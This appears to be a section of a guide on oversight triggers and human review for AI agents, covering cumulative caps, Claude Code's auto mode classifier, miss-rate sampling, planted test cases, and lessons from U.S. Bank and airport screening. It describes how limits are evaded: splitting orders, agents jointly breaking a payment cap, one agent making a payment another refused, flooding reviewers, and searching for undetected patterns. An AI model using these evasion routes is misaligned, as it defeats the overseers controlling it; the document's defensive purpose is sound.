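An AI can evade a limit on individual actions by splitting a large action into smaller ones. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) built a simulated market in which a check could refuse one order for 60 units but accept six orders for 10 units each. A cap on the account's total open orders prevented this.

Agents can together exceed a cap on total payments without anyone planning it. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a company whose service agents could each pay a customer up to $20, while its policy capped the total at $40 a quarter. The customer contacted five agents in turn and didn't mention earlier payments. In 47 of 60 runs, the agents together broke the cap, although every payment was within the individual limit. In about two thirds of those runs, the agent whose payment broke the cap could already see the earlier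 total.

The cap was written in a handbook, but no software enforced it. When the researchers added a check of the running total to the agents' shared payment step, none of 20 new runs exceeded $40. The new runs used a single model, which had broken the cap in only two of six earlier runs, but a check in the payment software should work with any model.

Adding up payments also flags honest customers. Suppose 10,000 honest customers each have an average of two problems a year, at random times, and receive a $15 credit for each problem. Another 20 customers invent problems and each collect five $20 credits every quarter, or $400 a year. A reviewer checks every credit that takes a customer over the limit and always decides correctly, and each review costs $5.

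| A credit goes to a reviewer if it takes the customer above | Honest customers reviewed in a year | Cost of reviews | Fraud prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 in one payment | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| $40 in a quarter | about 560 | $4,500 | $4,800 |
| $40 in a year | about 3,230 | $28,900 | $7,200 |
| $100 in a year | about 45 | $1,800 | $6,000 |

The limit on single payments catches nobody. The $40 quarterly limit catches all 20 dishonest customers but barely pays for itself, because about 560 honest customers also exceed it through bad luck. Applying the $40 limit to a whole year's total stops people from waiting for a new quarter, but sends almost a third of honest customers to review. The $100 annual limit does best here only because the dishonest customers keep coming back. Someone who collected $100 and left would never reach a reviewer.

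Risk is harder to add up across actions than money. If a guard gives every ordinary action a 0.5% chance of causing harm and treats the risks as independent, the estimated chance of harm over a 200-action session is 63%. Long sessions would then trigger a review just for being long, so the limit has to account for session length, or the total has to give less weight to older actions.

A cumulative limit also depends on knowing which acts to count together. A banned user who opens a second account starts again from zero. In some of Ma and colleagues' repaired runs, the finance agent refused a payment and another agent then made it under its own authority. The total stayed below the cap, but the refusal had no effect. The company could attach refusals to the customer's record, though a mistaken refusal would then count against the customer with every agent.

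The cap rarely interfered with trading in the simulated market. With all the checks switched on, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did about 15% less of the trading it was supposed to do, but the cap caused only nine of its 89 refused orders. Most were refused under a rule against quoting too many prices at once. Nandi and colleagues also warn that a cap can make an alarm look better than it is. If the cap refuses any total above twice a reference amount and the alarm sounds only at three times that amount, the alarm can never sound. The company then can't judge how well the alarm works from the absence of alerts.

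### Judging the act instead of the explanation

Auto mode's classifier never receives the agent's explanations. This offers some protection even against a model that has learned to conceal its reasons, because the model still has to take the harmful action.

A classifier that doesn't see the agent's explanation misses whatever the explanation would have revealed. For example, an agent's action may look innocent while its reasoning shows that it is preparing to do something the user forbade. Anthropic regards monitoring an agent's reasoning as a complement to judging its actions. A company can use a separate monitor for the reasoning and let it add escalations but never cancel them, so that a persuasive explanation can't stop an escalation the classifier has already triggered.

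### Setting aside broad permissions

A standing permission can let commands skip a trigger. When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code therefore ignores permissions broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as permission to run any Python script. It keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a tool that formats code. The user's settings file doesn't change, and the broad permissions apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

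The software now blocks commands that some users had explicitly allowed, which may tempt them to leave auto mode. Anthropic also acknowledges that its list of overly broad permissions is bound to be incomplete. A company can ban the acts it most wants to prevent. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks bans before permissions, so a developer's standing permission can't override a ban.

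Auto mode's classifier should also never approve certain acts, such as sending code or secrets outside the company. Someone with a good reason to do one of these things has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Because this takes deliberate effort, people are less likely to do it out of habit than to click a "don't ask again" button.

### Protecting the reviewer from a flood

An outsider can send many harmless requests before a harmful one so that the reviewer is no longer reading carefully when it arrives. Turan simulated this with the reviewer described earlier, who is reliable for the first 25 cases and then tires. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, a harmful action that followed 50 harmless ones got past the reviewer 40% of the time. When the guard escalated only 26%, the harmful action never got through with fewer than about 100 harmless ones before it. After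 about 250, it got through roughly 80% of the time at either escalation rate. Escalating fewer routine actions therefore means the attack needs more harmless requests, but doesn't prevent it.

Turan achieved the lower escalation rate by raising the guard's escalation threshold from a risk score of 10 to 35 out of 100. A harmful action that scored 20 would then go ahead without review, a risk the flooding figures don't measure. An outsider who could make a harmful action look mild therefore wouldn't need a flood to get it through.

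A company can limit its losses by sending actions on its "always ask" list to a separate reviewer who never receives routine cases. It can also pause any account or agent whose requests suddenly multiply, though this would sometimes stop legitimate work, for example when a faulty update makes thousands of ordinary tasks fail at once.

### Explicit and vague rules

If a company announces that purchases above $500 need approval, honest employees know when to ask for it, and an agent needs little judgement to comply. Anyone who wants to avoid approval also knows to keep each purchase at $500 or less.

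People can discover a fixed rule by testing it, so keeping the threshold secret helps less than it seems to. Nandi and colleagues wrote fixed rules to detect split orders meant to move a price. The rules flagged 64 of 100 sessions with randomly chosen order patterns. The researchers then ran a search program that tried many patterns and learned which ones raised alerts. It found 24 patterns that raised no alerts in 2,400 new sessions.

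A detector that learned from examples, instead of applying a few fixed limits, flagged all 2,400. It also flagged 15 of 100 sessions in which a large trader was behaving honestly. The researchers had trained it on patterns of the same general kind, so it might do much worse against a new method.

Takáts explains that when US regulators introduced the suspicious activity report in 1996, they deliberately left "suspicious" undefined. Launderers could not rely on a simple rule to avoid a report, and banks had to keep learning how laundering works. But the vague standard also left room for the defensive over-reporting described earlier, and an employee who must escalate "anything risky" may over-escalate for the same reason. Vague rules are also harder to apply consistently, and a customer whose payment is held up can't tell what to change.

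Claude Code combines the two approaches. Users can display the full list of default rules, but a classifier model judges whether a particular act breaks one. Honest users can therefore see what the classifier is likely to flag, but neither they nor outsiders can be sure how it will judge a borderline case.

A public limit can also be combined with random checks below it. Suppose a company reviews every purchase above $500 and a random 2% of the rest. If someone splits a $5,000 purchase into ten parts of $500, there is an 18% chance that at least one is reviewed. With 50 parts of $100, the chance is 64%, so splitting the purchase more finely makes a review more likely. An honest employee who buys one item below the limit is rarely interrupted.

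At 10,000 small purchases a day, these checks would take 200 reviews, or ten hours at three minutes each. They work only if the reviewer can see related purchases, because one $100 payment looks innocent by itself. The possibility of a check may deter a person who could lose an account or a job, but it won't deter an AI agent unless training has penalized being caught. The check can still find the split purchase even if it doesn't deter the agent.

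Random checks give little protection against actions that a company can't undo. If it reviewed only 2% of production database deletions, 49 in 50 would go ahead without review, so they should stay on the "always ask" list.

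## Measuring what the trigger missed

Random checks of cases below the limit are also the main way to learn what a trigger lets through. Reviewers see only escalated cases, so their records include every false alarm but no misses. Without random checks, people discover a miss only if someone complains, something visibly breaks, or someone happens to look.

### Why a falling escalation rate is hard to interpret

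Suppose a company's trigger used to escalate 200 cases a week, of which 40 needed a human. After an update to both the agent and the trigger, it escalates 100, of which 30 need a human. Reviewers have half as many cases, and precision has risen from 20% to 30%. The drop from 40 to 30 could mean that the agent now produces fewer cases that need a human, or that the trigger misses more of them.

| | Before | After, if the agent improved | After, if the trigger got worse |
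|---|---|---|---|
| Cases escalated | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Escalated cases that needed a human | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Misses | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Share of cases needing a human that the trigger caught | 80% | 94% | 60% |

The company's records contain only the first two rows. To fill in the others, someone has to review cases that the trigger did not escalate.

### Random review below the threshold

The simplest method is to draw unescalated cases at random and review them carefully. If a share p of them are misses, the chance that a sample of n cases contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample:

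$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If 3,000 sampled cases contain no miss, the true rate is therefore probably below 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

That is too weak when dangerous cases are rare. In the earlier example, 100 of a million daily decisions needed a human. A trigger that never fired would miss all 100, or one decision in 10,000, and a sample of 3,000 would contain no misses 74% of the time. A clean sample of that size therefore can't reliably distinguish a working trigger from one that is switched off. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean cases, or 1,500 hours of review at three minutes each.

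The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every miss in the sample. If they recognise only half, 3,000 clean cases support a limit of 0.2%. If they recognise only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, the limit is about 0.7%. Reviewers checking the sample should have more time per case than those working through the queue.

### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

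If the risk score is any good, misses should be more common just below the threshold than far below it. A company can review a larger share of those cases and correct for this when it estimates the total. If band h of the score contains N_h unescalated cases, and reviewers find m_h misses among the n_h they check, the estimated number of misses is

$$\hat M=\sum_h N_h\,\frac{m_h}{n_h}$$

The table uses invented figures for a month in which the trigger fired at a risk score of 70 out of 100.

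| Risk score | Cases not escalated | Cases reviewed | Misses found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–69 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 12 | 60 |
| 20–49 | 45,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 90 |
| 0–19 | 250,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 300,000 | 3,000 | 14 | 150 |

Without the weights, scaling up from 14 misses in 3,000 cases would give an estimate of 1,400 in all, more than nine times too many. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the warning against this mistake, known as verification bias, to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. But if the true total is 150, a simple random sample of 3,000 would contain only one or two misses on average, and none 22% of the time.

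If 450 of the escalated cases needed a human that month, the trigger caught about 75% of such cases. But finding no misses in 1,000 cases from the bottom band is weak evidence that the band has none. That result is consistent with a miss rate of up to 0.3%, or 750 misses among 250,000 cases, which would mean the trigger caught only a third of the cases that needed a human. Dangerous acts that the trigger scores as clearly safe end up in this band, so the company can't limit its reviews to cases near the threshold.

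The sample is more useful for deciding where to put the threshold. Lowering it to 50 would send reviewers 5,000 more cases a month, about 60 of which need a human. At $5 a review, that is about $417 for each case caught. Because the estimate is based on only 12 misses, the true cost could plausibly be anywhere from $240 to $800.

An AI judge could make the sample cheaper to review. Ham and colleagues propose a method that decides, case by case, whether to use an AI judge, a human, or a human after the AI. In their simulations, the method cost up to 39% less than using only humans or only AI, whichever was cheaper. The company first needs a set of cases that both humans and the AI have judged, to learn how the AI errs. A judge built on the same model as the trigger may miss the same cases, so people still need to check some of the cases that both the trigger and the judge passed.

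### A bank that stopped checking

For five years from 2007, U.S. Bank's investigators reviewed a sample of the transactions that fell just short of producing an alert. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank's staff concluded in November 2011 that, on average, half the transactions reviewed over the previous year had led to a suspicious activity report (SAR).

Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank ended the tests in April 2012. FinCEN concluded that it did so because the tests showed it was failing to deal with an ongoing problem. The bank had capped the number of alerts from its monitoring software, which let it employ fewer investigators. It had 30 investigators in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. An employee's notes described the number of alerts investigated as increasingly "based solely on staffing levels".

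A later review, mostly of six-month periods, led the bank to file 1,528 late suspicious activity reports on more than $318 million of activity that the suppressed alerts would have covered. FinCEN also fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

A SAR doesn't prove a crime, and a bank under scrutiny has reason to file one even in doubtful cases, so these figures may overstate what it missed. The 50% also applies only to transactions just below the thresholds. Still, by the bank's own standard, half of those transactions needed a report, which is strong evidence that the thresholds were too high.

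The bank missed some cases because its software muted repeat alerts, regardless of score. Once an account had produced an alert, it could not produce another from the same type of monitoring rule for 90 days, however suspicious its activity became. A review of just three rules found that this had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. A company should therefore sample from everything that did not reach a reviewer, including cases that scored above the threshold but that the software muted or dropped.

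### Planted test cases

A company can test its reviewers by placing a case it knows should be stopped in their queue and recording whether they stop it. This test bypasses the trigger, so it doesn't measure what the trigger misses. The company needs to measure both the trigger and the reviewers to know what share of dangerous acts the whole system stops. If the trigger catches 75% of dangerous acts and reviewers stop 80% of those, the system stops 60%.

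Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Software adds an image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and tells the screener immediately whether a suspected threat was planted. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at an international airport in Europe saw over four years. The software planted threats in 2.9% of the X-ray images.

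The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners detected 79% of these in 1,184 tests, a lower rate than for planted images. Screeners who scored one standard deviation above average on planted images had about 1.5 times the odds of detecting a real item. Planted cases can therefore show who needs help, but they overstate how many real threats people catch.

One reason is that planted threats are often too easy to see. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, report an 88% detection rate at a large European airport. The rate fell by about ten points when they excluded simple, uncluttered bags.

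Assessing one person takes many planted cases. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 were enough for a rough comparison between screeners, but decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, needed about 214 on average. If 2.9% of the requests in an approval queue were planted, a reviewer would have to judge about 3,450 requests to see 100 planted ones. A company can assess a team much sooner. With 200 planted cases spread across ten reviewers, a measured rate of 80% would be accurate to within about six points.

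Researchers know of several side effects, though not how large all of them are.

- **Unrealistic cases.** In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners judged that 34% of planted images looked artificial in some way or showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The later study estimated that badly aligned images raised the detection rate by only about one percentage point.
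- **Familiarity.** Detection of planted images rose over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied. They could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images.
- **False reassurance.** A screener who learns that a suspicious bag contains no planted threat may wrongly assume that it contains no threat at all.
- **More false alarms.** As in the search experiments described earlier, making targets more common may also lead reviewers to refuse more harmless requests. Buser and colleagues had no usable count of false alarms.

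The results also have to reach someone who will use them. GAO found in 2016 that some US airports had not reported their screeners' results on such tests between 2009 and 2014, and that the responsible agency did not systematically look for national trends.

For an AI agent, a planted command should look like the agent's ordinary requests, and the software must prevent it from running. The company should also plant harmless commands and count how many the reviewers refuse.

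### Replaying saved runs

A company that has cases with known answers can test a new threshold on them without running the agent again. Chatrath and colleagues did this in their READY framework with the 750 audits of patient records described earlier. For each audit, they saved the agent's verdict, its stated confidence and whether the verdict was right. For any threshold, a program could then count how many audits would go to a reviewer and how many of the remaining verdicts were wrong.

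If you try many thresholds on the same cases, the one that performs best probably did so partly by chance. Chatrath and colleagues therefore chose each threshold on half of the cases, aiming five percentage points above the target, and tested it on the other half. With that margin, 95% of the chosen policies met their target with the required confidence, compared with 46% without it. A company that adjusts its threshold after seeing the test results needs new cases to test it again.

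Chatrath and colleagues knew the right answer for every audit in their benchmark, but a company's logs contain a reviewer's verdict only for the cases it escalated. The company can replay those logs to see what it would lose by escalating fewer cases, but not what it would gain by escalating more. The random sample supplies verdicts on cases the company didn't escalate.

Replay works for these audits because the agent had finished before anyone decided whether to review the result. If a trigger interrupts the agent partway through, a different threshold would change what happens next. Suppose that in a saved run the agent deletes a test database at step five, finds that the login still fails, and asks for a production password at step nine. Under a stricter trigger, a person might have stopped the deletion and pointed out an expired credential. The request at step nine would then never have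 happened, so a replay that counts it as an escalation overestimates the reviewers' work. The agent might also have responded to a refusal by trying something riskier that doesn't appear in the saved run.

Chatrath and colleagues recommend testing such policies by running the agent under them or simulating the process. This is slower than replaying saved runs, and someone has to play the reviewer. Replay can still narrow the options, because a saved run remains accurate up to the first step where the new threshold would have stopped the agent. The company can count how many runs would be interrupted at least once, then test only the most promising thresholds with full runs.

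### A regulator without measures

FinCEN has kept the $10,000 threshold for currency transaction reports (CTRs) for decades without a way to tell whether it works. GAO found in 2024 that FinCEN had no performance goals or measures specific to CTRs, although they make up about three quarters of the reports it receives under the Bank Secrecy Act. FinCEN did measure how useful Bank Secrecy Act reports were overall, but with surveys that GAO had previously found unreliable.

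Congress had ordered the Treasury to review the threshold and the reporting requirements by January 2022, but the Treasury had not issued its findings by July 2024. FinCEN officials blamed competing priorities for the delay in reviewing the requirements.

Forms can accumulate little-used information in the meantime, as the currency transaction report (CTR) did. Banks filled in the customer's gender on 77% of CTRs, though an estimated 60% of law enforcement agencies rarely or never used it. FinCEN already recorded which reports agencies opened, but it had no target for those figures, so no result would have forced a decision.

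Better measures would have given investigators and banks the same figures to argue about. The threshold might still not have changed, because the two sides also disagree about how much a rarely used report is worth. GAO recommends setting a goal, collecting data on progress towards it, and using the data to make decisions, whereas U.S. Bank collected the data but did not act on it.

### A procedure for changing a threshold

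A company can avoid both failures by deciding in advance what it will measure and which results will lead to a change. It needs at least these figures, separately for each type of action:

| Figure | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases escalated | The system's log | Can fall for good or bad reasons |
| Precision | Reviewers' verdicts | Leaves out misses |
| Estimated misses in each score band | Weighted random sample | Uncertain where misses are rare |
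| Share of planted cases that reviewers stop | Planted cases | May overstate performance on real ones |
| Time per review and requests nobody answered | The queue's log | Doesn't show whether decisions were right |
| Harm discovered later | Incidents and complaints | Leaves out quiet misses |

One named person should be responsible for each threshold, including both the misses and the cost of reviews. Someone else should measure what the trigger missed. At U.S. Bank, according to FinCEN, the employee who managed the monitoring software also prepared the reports validating it. The agent should not be able to change the threshold.

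The owner should lower a risk threshold, and so escalate more cases, when catching a miss just below it costs less than the harm the miss would do. In the worked example, that means lowering it to 50 if a typical miss does more than about $417 of harm. If reviewers don't have time for the extra cases, the owner should write down how many misses the company is accepting and what it would cost to catch them. U.S. Bank made the same kind of choice with its caps, but its compliance chief removed mention of them from a presentation meant for the chief executive.

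The owner should raise the threshold when cases just above it rarely need a human. Suppose reviewers examined 2,000 cases scoring between 70 and 79, at a cost of $10,000, and only two needed a human. If missing such a case does $1,000 of harm, the reviews cost more than the harm they prevent. Even if the count was low by chance and seven would be normal, finding each one would cost more than $1,400. Before raising the threshold, the owner should check the planted cases to make sure the reviewers weren't approving dangerous acts.

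Jarmak recommends giving an agent more freedom one step at a time within a single type of action, and not counting its record on one type as evidence for another. An agent that has issued thousands of correct refunds has not shown that it can change suppliers' bank details. After raising a threshold, the company should sample heavily from the cases it has stopped escalating.

The agent must run again if the model, tools or mix of cases changes, because the old runs no longer represent it. If only the costs or the target have changed, Chatrath and colleagues recalculate from the saved runs.

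A publicised miss creates pressure to lower the threshold immediately. If the company already estimates 150 misses a month, a news story about one of them reveals almost nothing about how common they are. The company may learn that a miss does more harm than it assumed, or that a certain kind of act gets through, and either could justify a change. But if the act scored 12, a threshold low enough to catch it would add more than 50,000 reviews a month in the worked example, at a cost of over $250,000. Always requiring approval for that kind of act would probably cost far less.

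The company can also decide beforehand how many serious misses would be surprising. If it expects an average of two a year, it will have four or more in about one year in seven by chance, but six or more in only one year in 60. Six or more in a year should therefore prompt a full review of the trigger. If it expects one a century, a single serious miss is strong evidence that its estimate was too low.

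False alarms rarely make the news, so a company that reacts to every publicised miss will keep lowering its threshold and never raise it. It can counter this by giving every emergency change an end date. The person on duty could lower the threshold at once, but the old value would return after 30 days unless the owner showed that the extra reviews had found enough cases to be worthwhile.
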